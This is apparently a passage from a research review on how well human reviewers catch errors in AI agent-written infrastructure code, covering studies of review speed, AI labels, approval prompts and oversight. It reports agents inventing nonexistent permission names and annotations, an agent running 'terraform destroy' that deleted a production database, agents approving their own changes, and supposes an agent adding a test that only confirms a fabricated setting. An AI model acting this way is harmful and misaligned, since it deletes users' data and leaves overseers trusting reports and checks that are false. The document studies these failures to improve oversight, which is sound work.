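Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones give them too much to read. That is possible, but a later bug fix is only a loose proxy for a bug the reviewer missed. Across all sizes, the study labels 57.5% of the files as buggy, which is too high to be a plausible rate of missed bugs. The later fix might have repaired a fault that predated the first pull request, or adapted the code to a new requirement. The researchers checked a sample of 384 commits and confirmed that their keywords identified bug fixes accurately. They could not check whether the previous reviewer could have caught the bug, and they describe the labels as a practical proxy.

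The pattern may also have nothing to do with review, because a pull request that changes two files is often a repair to troublesome code, which soon needs another repair. The study did not control for how complex the files were or how often people changed them, so it can't rule this out. The link between size and presumed bugs was weak overall, at 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These findings are not a good reason to aim for ten files. The experiment by Baum and colleagues used known defects, and its results favoured the small change. The larger study is still a warning that a low file count doesn't make a change safe, particularly if the code needed to judge it is elsewhere. Like other counts of later problems, it provides little evidence about invented names that a system silently accepts.

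In the same data, the share of files with a presumed bug rose slightly down the list, from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. Here too, the kind of file that tends to come late in the alphabet may explain some of the difference. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, only 42.4% of reviewers said they kept to the default order.

### A generated change of 1,500 lines

Suppose that an agent produces a change of 1,500 lines in 12 files. The time a reviewer needs depends on the reading speed:

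| Reading speed | Time for 1,500 lines | Average time per line |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 7.5 hours | 18 seconds |
| 300 lines an hour | 5 hours | 12 seconds |
| 500 lines an hour | 3 hours | 7 seconds |
| 1,000 lines an hour | 1.5 hours | 4 seconds |

Kemerer and Paulk found the slowest speed effective, and SmartBear's advice corresponds roughly to the next two. AgileConnection's article concludes that at more than 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. Someone who approves the change after half an hour has gone through it at 3,000 lines an hour.

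Few reviewers have three to five hours for one change. Bacchelli cites a 2019 survey in which about 70% of developers spent between two and eight hours a week on all their code reviews. A team that followed the 400-line maximum would also have to split the review into four sessions, and the reviewer would need to remember the code from the first session during the fourth.

The number of files matters too. Rahman and colleagues estimated that each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that any one file receives a comment by about 8.7%. From two files to 12, the reduction compounds ten times:

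(1 − 0.087)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The odds of a comment on a given file thus fall to about 40% of what they were. If a file in a two-file change had a 50% chance of a comment (odds of 1), a file in the 12-file change would have odds of 0.4, or a chance of about 29%. This assumes that each added file lowers the odds by the same proportion.

Fewer comments per file don't necessarily mean less careful reading. If a reviewer read every file with equal care and always left exactly one comment, each file would have a 50% chance of receiving it in a two-file change and about an 8% chance in a 12-file change. That drop is steeper than the one the researchers estimated. The viewing times that Fregnan and colleagues recorded are more direct evidence that people look less at later files.

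### What carries over to a single invented name

Speed, size and order can all affect whether a reviewer properly reads a particular line. That should matter for an invented name as much as for any other defect. Reading the line is only the first step, however, and the earlier formula for catching an invented name took it for granted. With *r* as the chance that the reviewer properly reads the line, the formula becomes:

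P(catch) = *r* × [*k* + (1 − *k*) × *l* × *s*]

The earlier example used illustrative values for the chances that a reviewer already knows the name is false, looks it up otherwise, and gets the right answer from the lookup. Together, these gave a 26% chance of catching the name. If a hurried reviewer properly reads only 60% of the lines, the chance falls to 16%. Slowing down to read every line only brings it back to 26%. To do better, the reviewer has to spend some of the extra time on lookups.

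The recommended speeds leave little time for looking up names. At 300 to 500 lines an hour, a one-minute lookup takes as long as reading five to eight lines. The shop's pull request, at just under 40 lines, had two names that neither Terraform nor Kubernetes compares with a schema. A 1,500-line change with the same proportion would have about 75, and looking them up would add an hour and a quarter to the three to five hours of reading. The real number would probably be lower, since long configurations tend to repeat names. But the reviewer could look up those names without reading the rest of the change, in which case neither reading speed nor the position of the file would matter much.

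Working memory probably makes little difference to faults B and C. Each is a single name that the reviewer can check against one page of documentation. Fault D is more like a delocalized defect, because the promise of failover is in the description and the evidence against it is in the database block. In a long change, the reviewer may have read hundreds of lines between the two.

Splitting the shop's pull request into three might therefore help reviewers catch fault D, even though splitting did not improve detection in the experiment. The failover claim would then appear alone above a single new line about backups, so the mismatch would be easier to see. The reviewer would still have to open the unchanged part of the database block, which review tools often hide, to confirm that `multi_az` isn't already there.

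## Whether polished code and AI authorship change how carefully people review

Reading every line of the shop's pull request doesn't help much if the reviewer assumes each name is real. With the earlier illustrative values, a reviewer who reads every line and has a 20% chance of looking up an unfamiliar name catches an invented one 26% of the time. If the code's polish lowered the chance of a lookup to 10%, the reviewer would catch the invented name 18% of the time. If a warning that AI wrote the code raised the chance of a lookup to 30%, the reviewer would catch it 34% of the time.

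Nobody appears to have measured whether polish or AI authorship changes how carefully people review infrastructure code. For ordinary program code, researchers have tested the effects of complexity and AI labels fairly directly, and the effect of polish less directly.

### The argument that generated errors are harder to see

In the blog post *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), Spinellis argues that people need to understand a system better when they work with AI than when they work without it. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code alone has to understand it first, because otherwise the change probably won't work. But when a generated change already passes the automatic tests, a reviewer isn't forced to understand it, and may approve it while wrongly believing that they do.

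People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Spinellis cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overestimate how well they do it. Another example is the illusion of explanatory depth, which psychologists demonstrated by asking students to explain devices such as can openers and photocopiers. The students understood the devices much less well than they thought.

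Human programmers introduce faults in many ways, including slips, overload and misread requirements. Spinellis thinks a reviewer can probably detect most of these faults by thinking differently from the author. But a language model writes likely continuations of text, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the problem. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person accepts a wrong recommendation, such as the invented permission action (fault B) or the invented annotation (fault C). It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something the machine failed to handle, such as the missing failover setting (fault D).

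Spinellis bases this argument on general psychology and presents no new data on code review. The argument fits invented names well, since they tend to follow real naming patterns. Its point about understanding fits infrastructure code less well, because people could always write this kind of code without understanding it. A person who copies a nonexistent annotation from a forum post gets no error either.

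Generated errors can also look absurd. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked 28 people to check and repair Java code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In a program for managing a zoo, Copilot had given the lions feathers. In another task, it had written the example answers into the program, which baffled several participants because no human programmer would do it. Copilot was much weaker then than coding agents are now. If newer models make fewer absurd errors, their remaining errors will be harder to spot on average, but that is a guess.

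The opposing view is that reviewers who know about these risks check more carefully. Spinellis ends by urging reviewers to be more vigilant, which assumes that they can be.

### What experts made of a polished specification

The best evidence on polish comes from interface specifications, which define the operations a program offers to other programs and the data each operation needs. In *The Perfection Paradox*, Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google and MIT, gave 16 experts three specifications for a children's social media platform. Experienced engineers had written two, and a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on Google's design rules had written the third.

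The experts rated each specification from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without knowing who had written it. The AI specification scored higher than both human ones on ten dimensions and tied with one of them on the eleventh, which concerns how much of a task each step completes. These are four of the average scores:

| Dimension | First human specification | AI specification | Second human specification |
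|---|---|---|---|
| How easily a developer can explore and understand it | 3.06 | 3.75 | 2.69 |
| Consistency | 3.06 | 3.50 | 3.13 |
| Fulfilment of the requirements | 2.00 | 3.19 | 2.31 |
| How much of a task each step completes | 3.06 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The request mentioned parental monitoring, but the AI specification gave parents no way to block categories of content or restrict which accounts their children followed. Some experts also objected that it handled likes and comments in the same simple way, although large systems usually need stronger guarantees for comments. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the specification's polish created an "illusion of correctness" and made its underlying structure harder to criticise.

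That conclusion goes further than the data. The researchers planted no errors and didn't count how many experts missed each weakness, so the study provides no detection rate. The experts gave the AI specification only middling scores, and some found serious faults in it. It may also have deserved to score higher than the human specifications, which did even worse at meeting the requirements. The study included only one AI specification, so it's hard to know how far the results apply to others.

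After the ratings, the researchers asked the experts to identify the AI specification, and only three of the 16 chose correctly. If 16 people guessed at random among three specifications, three or fewer would be right about one time in six, although the paper describes the result as significantly worse than chance. The result shows that the experts couldn't recognise the AI's work. It is weak evidence that the polish misled them, but many of those who got it wrong cited the specification's consistency as a sign of an experienced human designer.

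Participants in the Copilot experiment did no better. Tang and colleagues told only half of them that a model had written the code, and 11 of the 14 who weren't told didn't realise it. Reviewers therefore can't be expected to take more care with AI-written code unless something identifies it.

Polished code may also help reviewers. Eleven of the 28 participants praised the generated code's style and readability, and one called it a good starting point for checking. Clear variable names and regular formatting make a program easier to follow, which should make logic errors easier to find. They don't help reviewers spot an invented name such as `s3:DeleteObjects`, which looks like a real AWS permission whether or not the code around it is tidy.

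A clear explanation is another kind of polish. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs for each of four real security flaws. Apart from correctness, participants favoured repairs that clearly showed how they fixed the flaw, kept the program's existing functions and looked easy to install. These preferences were sensible because both repairs had already passed the relevant tests, but an agent can describe an invented firewall annotation as clearly as a real one. The experiment didn't test whether people noticed bad repairs, so it doesn't show how often a clear explanation leads them to accept an error.

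A proper test of the effect of polish would require putting the same known error into tidy and untidy versions of the same code, and none of these studies did that. Polish might well make reviewers less careful, but there is little evidence that it does.

### Complex code and the acceptance of wrong suggestions

The evidence on complexity is better. Singh and colleagues, in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), studied when people too readily accept code suggested during review. Review tools such as GitHub's let one person suggest replacement code that another can accept with a single click. The study asked 385 participants to review a code change that included such a suggestion.

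Participants saw either simple or complex code, with a label attributing the suggestion to a person or an AI system. Accepting an incorrect suggestion counted as over-compliance, and rejecting a correct one as under-compliance.

People who reviewed the more complex code accepted incorrect suggestions significantly more often. The researchers had expected this because complex code takes more mental effort and leaves people less certain, making a ready-made answer more attractive. The abstract gives no percentages.

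Singh and colleagues deliberately varied complexity and assigned each participant to one condition, so their result is clearer evidence that complexity itself matters than the working-memory experiment by Baum and colleagues. Keeping a change short therefore helps only partly, because a few lines can still be hard to understand.

The permission rule in the shop's pull request is short but fairly complex. To understand it, the reviewer has to know that `Deny` overrides permissions granted elsewhere, that the asterisk at the end of the resource name covers every file in the bucket, and that the rule applies only to the shop's application. After working that out, the reviewer may have little energy left to ask whether `s3:DeleteObjects` exists. That question is no harder to answer for a complex rule than for a simple one, because AWS's list of actions is the same for both. If the experiment's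 result carries over, complexity would mainly make the reviewer less likely to ask it.

If people in the experiment had shown automation bias, trusting suggestions because a machine made them, they should have accepted more of the incorrect ones with an AI label. The researchers found no statistically supported difference between the labels, and no sign that the effect of complexity depended on the label. Some of what looks like automation bias in code review may therefore be a more general habit of accepting a ready-made answer when the alternative is hard work. An agent could still make this problem worse because it supplies so many ready-made answers.

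### Whether an AI label makes people check more

Singh and colleagues found no supported effect of labels. A large effect would probably have shown up among 385 people, but a small one could have gone undetected. The label was also just a word on a screen. Reviewers who work with the same agent every day know its habits, and that knowledge could change their behaviour in ways that a label doesn't.

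The Copilot experiment did find an effect, with informed participants fixing 57.7% of the bugs (about 97 of 168 possible fixes) and uninformed participants fixing 44.6% (about 75 of 168). The informed group did better on eight of the 12 bugs, worse on one and equally well on three.

The two groups also worked differently:

| Average per task | Informed | Uninformed | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
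| Uses of search and code-tracing features | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Interactions with Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |
| Time spent reading the task instructions | 48.6 seconds | 67.4 seconds | 0.029 |
| Self-reported effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the information had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The difference in bugs fixed barely meets that standard, at 0.042, and the differences in searching and Copilot use don't. With 14 people in each group and so many comparisons, one or two differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

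The task also differed from ordinary review. The researchers told everyone to check and repair the code, and gave them 20 minutes for each of three small programs. Nobody could approve the code after a quick look. The label may have helped people who were already looking for bugs to search more effectively, but that doesn't mean it would make a hurried reviewer start searching. Most participants were students. They also couldn't browse the internet, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether a label leads people to consult documentation.

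When people review infrastructure code, where they direct their extra attention may matter more than how much they give. In interviews, several participants said they expected a model to make mistakes in logic and a person to make mistakes in details. One said that for many similar blocks of generated code, "I would trust the LLM", but that they would double-check the logic. Another said they focused much more on structure because they assumed the model would do better with syntax.

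That approach may have suited small Java programs, but it could backfire with infrastructure code. Configuration files contain many similar blocks, and an invented annotation can be one line in a long list of real ones. A reviewer who concentrates on the logic of the shop's manifest after learning that an agent wrote it will find no errors there, because the manifest directs traffic to the right application on the right port. The only mistake is a detail of the kind these participants trusted the model to get right.

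The informed group also spent about a quarter less time on the task instructions, which described what the program was supposed to do. If reviewers of agent-written changes do the same, they may be less likely to notice when the code doesn't match the request, as when the shop's engineer asked for failover and never got it. But the code's comments contained much of the same information as the instructions, so the participants may not have missed anything.

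Authorship labels can affect which code people prefer without helping them find errors. In the security experiment by Iannone and colleagues, models wrote every repair. After participants chose one repair from each pair, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the two and let them choose again. Some participants seemed to switch to the repair labeled as human-written, and some admitted this bias, but most ignored the label. The code hadn't changed, so new technical evidence couldn't explain the switches.

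An older experiment found a similar reluctance. Huang and colleagues used eye tracking and brain imaging while 37 students reviewed pull requests labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students accepted fewer of the machine-labelled changes, though the effect was small. The machine in the labels was an automated repair tool that predated today's coding agents.

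An AI label sometimes makes people more suspicious, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at telling good changes from bad ones. A reviewer who rejected half of an agent's changes at random would stop about half of the invented names, but also about half of the good changes. Only the Copilot experiment, which was small, found that people who knew about the AI authorship dealt with more of the actual errors. The much larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, which counted correct and incorrect decisions separately, found no supported benefit.

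### What practitioners say they do

*Plausible Is Not Enough* also reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Each person answered matching questions about changes that seemed to be written mainly by a human and changes that seemed to be written mainly by an AI system. For AI-written changes, 64.9% reported lower initial trust and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approval.

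Three other answers differed sharply between the two kinds of change:

| Answer | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if some uncertainty remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause the review because nobody clearly owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers suggest that reviewers are aware of the risk and try to compensate. But most respondents did not choose to block an AI-written change when they were still uncertain about it. The survey also relied on self-reports, and professional code reviewers know they are expected to say they are cautious.

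*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined the AI policies of 118 popular open-source projects and found that 88 required a human in the loop. The testing tool Selenium, for example, tells contributors to read, review and understand all AI-assisted output before they request a review. Such a rule makes contributors responsible for the output, but it can't ensure that they know which interfaces and features are real.

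### What the records of real reviews contain

People appear to be much less cautious in real projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and only 15.9% had a review in which people visibly took part.

These figures suggest that people neglect AI-written changes in particular, but a comparison within the same projects points elsewhere. The researchers found a set of projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests:

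| Review on record | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In the shared projects, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The share of agent-written changes with no recorded review was less than half that in the full set. A project's general habits therefore seem to matter more than whether an agent wrote the change. However, the study did not adjust for the size or complexity of the changes, which could hide a difference in how people treat the two kinds.

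On agent-written pull requests, 25.9% of people's comments were commands to an AI agent, such as an instruction to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. The remaining comments included technical objections, thanks, notices about merging and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"). The researchers put these in one category because they couldn't separate them reliably. Some of the changes in the "people and AI agents" row may therefore have received no human judgement beyond a brief command.

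Review by AI agents alone may not be independent. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. In 928 of them, an AI agent started the review of agent-written code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work. If an agent has invented a permission because its name fits AWS's naming pattern, the same pattern may lead the agent to accept the name on review.

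Zhong and colleagues also found that conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed agent-written code rather than human-written code. This is weak evidence of extra care, because the increase is small, from an average of 1.76 comments to about 1.97, and some of the extra comments came from the agents. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move part of a change into a separate pull request and later said that it couldn't create one. The reviewer spent much of the exchange finding out what the agent could do rather than checking whether the code was right.

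The content of the comments differed too. Questions aimed at understanding the code made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code but only 17% on agent-written code. Comments that proposed a change without asking a question or identifying a weakness were more common on agent-written code, at 32.6% versus 11.7%. Reviewers apparently treat an agent more as something to instruct than as a colleague who can explain a decision.

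Reviewers asking fewer questions could make invented names harder to catch. A question like "Where did you find this annotation?" might expose fault C, because a human author would have to look for the documentation and would discover that there was none. An agent might also search and correct itself, but it could instead confidently explain a setting that doesn't exist, so the reviewer would still need to check the documentation.

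### How stated caution and thin records fit together

The survey and the project records seem to conflict because they measure different things. The practitioners compared how they review AI-written and human-written changes, whereas the records mostly show how many changes anyone commented on. Suppose a team receives 100 agent-written pull requests, and its reviewer has time for only 16 but spends twice as long on each as on a colleague's work. The reviewer can truthfully report being more careful with AI-written code, although 84 of the changes have no human review.

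Reviewers can also check code carefully without leaving a record, because GitHub doesn't show that they inspected tests, checked the surrounding code or ran the change on their own computers unless they write a comment. Survey respondents gave these checks more priority when an AI system had written the change. Duma and colleagues couldn't distinguish a silent approval from no review, so they counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, and their figures probably understate how many changes people looked at.

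Caution can reduce the number of recorded reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that apparently draws on the same 239 respondents, reports that reviewers are more likely to defer or reject an AI-written change if it lacks a clear purpose, evidence of testing or a responsible owner. A maintainer who distrusts such a change and ignores it leaves no recorded review, just like one who merges it unread. The tables in the study by Duma and colleagues don't separate merged changes from abandoned ones, so they can't show how much unreviewed code went into use.

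The survey respondents may also be unusually careful, or may overestimate their own care. No study appears to have tested either possibility by surveying reviewers and then checking their reviews.

Even if reviewers are as careful as they report, the checks they favour are poorly suited to catching invented names that a system silently accepts. Running the shop's manifest on a test cluster would produce no error from the invented annotation. Reasoning through critical cases, which 55.2% of respondents considered sufficient evidence for an AI-written change, would mean thinking about how the firewall handles a malicious request, which assumes there is a firewall. If a reviewer asked for more evidence, the agent might add a passing test that confirms only that the manifest contains `aws-load-balancer-firewall-enabled`.

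## What a human approval shows

If the shop's reviewer approves the pull request, the team has a record of who approved it and when. The record is the same whether the reviewer looked up `s3:DeleteObjects` in AWS's list or approved it without checking. The approval is reassuring only if reviewers in that position would usually have rejected a bad change.

### When an approval counts as oversight

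Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat oversight as a way of reducing risk. They argue that the person overseeing a system must be able to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a risk and how to avert it, be in a fit state to act, and want to reduce the risk. The person doesn't need perfect knowledge, but even an expert can fail if the job is so dull that their attention drifts.

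At an approval gate, this means the approver can see the relevant facts, has the time and knowledge to judge them, and can refuse. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person make a difference. The power to refuse is a pseudo-option if a manager routinely overrules refusals, or if the pipeline has already applied the change when the approval request arrives.

A reviewer who meets all these conditions might still approve everything. So a team also needs evidence that its reviewers reject bad changes much more often than good ones. Approval records alone can't provide this evidence, because they don't identify which changes were bad.

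An approver can also know the tools well but lack one decisive fact. Alexey Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, describes such a case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. In February 2026, Grigorev was setting up a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, which Grigorev had left on an old computer. Without that file, Terraform started creating duplicates of existing resources. While deleting the duplicates, the agent proposed running `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and didn't stop it.

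The agent had meanwhile unpacked the old state file, which listed the live infrastructure of a course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, with two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. AWS recovered the data about a day later. Grigorev said in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the deletion was not a failure of a formal approval gate. But a prompt showing only the words `terraform destroy` would not have revealed the swapped file. A Terraform plan would have listed the database among the resources it would destroy, and Grigorev now reads every plan before running the command personally.

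The 2026 paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies the same weakness in approval prompts generally. They show commands but not their effects on files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of trouble that the researchers examined. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

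### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest test of what people refuse at a command prompt comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. (Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.)

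Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. With this many people, sampling error is about two percentage points in either direction. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit or fatigue could easily explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

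In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run commands. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would approve them too, but combined with the experiment, the high approval rate suggests that many people approve without reading. By June 2026, 62% of users had also at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

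People reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, more than at any other gate, so they are evidently willing to refuse when they get a short description of work that hasn't started. Nobody counted how many of the rejected plans were bad, so 39% isn't a detection rate. A user might reject a sound plan after changing their mind about the task. Plans also contain few of the code's names, which gives people little chance to notice fault B, the invented permission action, or fault C, the invented firewall annotation.

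The experiment has several limits. Anthropic published it to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, and a low score for the human testers supported that decision. The testers weren't working on their own systems and had little to lose. Some may have reasoned that a dangerous command could do no real damage in a test environment. But knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful.

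Dangerous commands are also easier to spot than invented names. Someone who knows shell commands can see the danger in the prompt itself, whereas the invented `s3:DeleteObjects` looks like a real permission. People clicking through prompts would therefore probably catch fewer than 13.6% of invented names. Pull request reviewers have a better chance because they make one considered decision, with the changed lines on screen and documentation within reach. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers did better than 13.6% even on the harder of the two security flaws. The 13.6% figure comes from command prompts, so it is only a rough warning about code review.

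Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who reported carefully checking most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often let at least one kind of action, such as running a command, proceed without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative, and knowing about incidents may simply reflect heavier use. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or "a need to keep moving" rather than growing trust.

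Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and its earlier post says the classifier doesn't replace careful human review there. This advice is consistent with the experiment if careful reviewers do much better than the average tester. They may well, but neither post reports how many dangerous commands a careful reviewer catches.

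### How much an approval should reassure

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an approval is worth. Let *p* be the chance, before review, that a change contains a fabrication. Let *d* be the share of changes with a fabrication that the reviewer refuses, and *g* the share of good changes that the reviewer refuses. Then:

P(fabrication | approved) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

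Suppose *p* is 10%, *d* is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, and *g* is 3%, the share of all command prompts that people refuse in normal use. These inputs are illustrative, since they come from different people doing different tasks, and nobody appears to have measured any of them for infrastructure code.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a fabrication, and the reviewer refuses about 14 of them and 27 of the other 900. Of the 959 approved changes, 86 contain a fabrication, so approval lowers the chance of one only from 10% to 9.0%. If the reviewer caught 80% of the fabrications and still refused 27 of the other changes, 20 of the 893 approved changes would contain one, or 2.2%.

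| Detection rate (*d*) | Chance of a fabrication after approval | Chance of a fabrication after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 13.6% | 9.0% | 33% |
| 26% | 7.8% | 49% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 65% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 75% |

In the first row, an approval provides no information, because the reviewer is equally likely to refuse good and bad changes. The gate only appears to be working because the reviewer refuses 30 of the 1,000 changes. At 13.6%, a refusal is much more informative than an approval. The reviewer refuses so few good changes that a refusal more than triples the probability that a change contains a fabrication.

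Adding approvers helps less than one might expect. Each approval multiplies the odds that a change contains a fabrication by (1 − *d*) / (1 − *g*), which is 0.89 for the reviewer who catches 13.6% of fabrications and 0.21 for the one who catches 80%. Matching one approval from the stronger reviewer would take 14 from reviewers like the weaker one, and together those 14 would also reject about a third of good changes. Even this estimate assumes that the reviewers judge independently, but several engineers may share the same mistaken belief, and one reviewer's approval may lead the next to check less carefully.

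The chance that an approved change contains a fabrication also depends on how common fabrications are before review. If only 1% of changes contain one and reviewers catch 13.6% of those, 0.9% of approved changes still contain one. Approved changes are then mostly free of fabrications because the agent rarely invents anything, but the team may wrongly credit its reviewers.

### What the approver can see

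Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how often 80 volunteers approved requests from an AI agent. Each volunteer judged six legitimate requests and six that broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user had allowed an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file. The auditor was an approved recipient, but the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

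The researchers compared four kinds of prompt, with 20 people assigned to each. The last column below applies Bayes' rule to their results, again assuming that 10% of requests are bad.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Chance that an approved request is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 6.3% |
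| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 5.1% |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 4.0% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 3.0% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts may also have helped. After adjustment, bad approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, which is consistent with no effect. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the bad requests.

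With the least informative prompt, participants still refused 45% of the bad requests, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The participants made only 12 decisions each, so they had less time to fall into a habit. Half of their requests were bad, which probably kept them alert. A reviewer who rarely sees invented names in pull requests doesn't have that frequent reminder to check for them.

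In this experiment, the fuller prompts contained everything people needed to judge the request. For fault B, a fuller prompt wouldn't be enough. A complete history of the agent's actions could show when the agent wrote `s3:DeleteObjects`, but only AWS's list of actions shows that no such permission exists.

### What doubled output did to review

Reviewers may have all the facts they need but too little time to judge them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

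By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company had also grown, and the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 to 61 lines.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of how the company absorbed the extra work:

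| Human review | Before, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, for the corresponding 310 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number without any human review grew about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that each reviewer had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed discussion, and that silent approvals and automated reviewers handled the remaining pull requests. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but careful reading seems unlikely to have doubled while their written comments didn't increase.

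He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed roughly level, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers acknowledge that these measures are coarse. Like other counts of later problems, they would miss most invented names that are accepted without an error. The company encouraged AI use and set no spending limits, so its experience may not be typical.

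In open-source projects, however, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. Maintainers may have become more careful after initially merging agents' work unchecked.

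However, in 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. If the engineer who requested the shop's changes also approved them, that engineer would know exactly what the archive needs but might already have accepted the agent's account of how the code provides it.

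### A configuration error that passed peer review

Cloudflare (2025), which runs a large internet network, describes one of its own configuration errors that passed peer review. The company doesn't mention AI, and the error wasn't an invented name, but the case shows how long an approved mistake can remain harmless.

Cloudflare operates 1.1.1.1, a public service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. On June 6, 2025, a configuration change for another service, not yet in use, accidentally included a reference to the addresses of 1.1.1.1. The error had no immediate effect, so no alarm went off. On July 14, a second change added a test location to the unused service and caused the whole network to refresh its configuration. Cloudflare's data centres stopped announcing the addresses of 1.1.1.1, and most users of 1.1.1.1 lost the service for 62 minutes.

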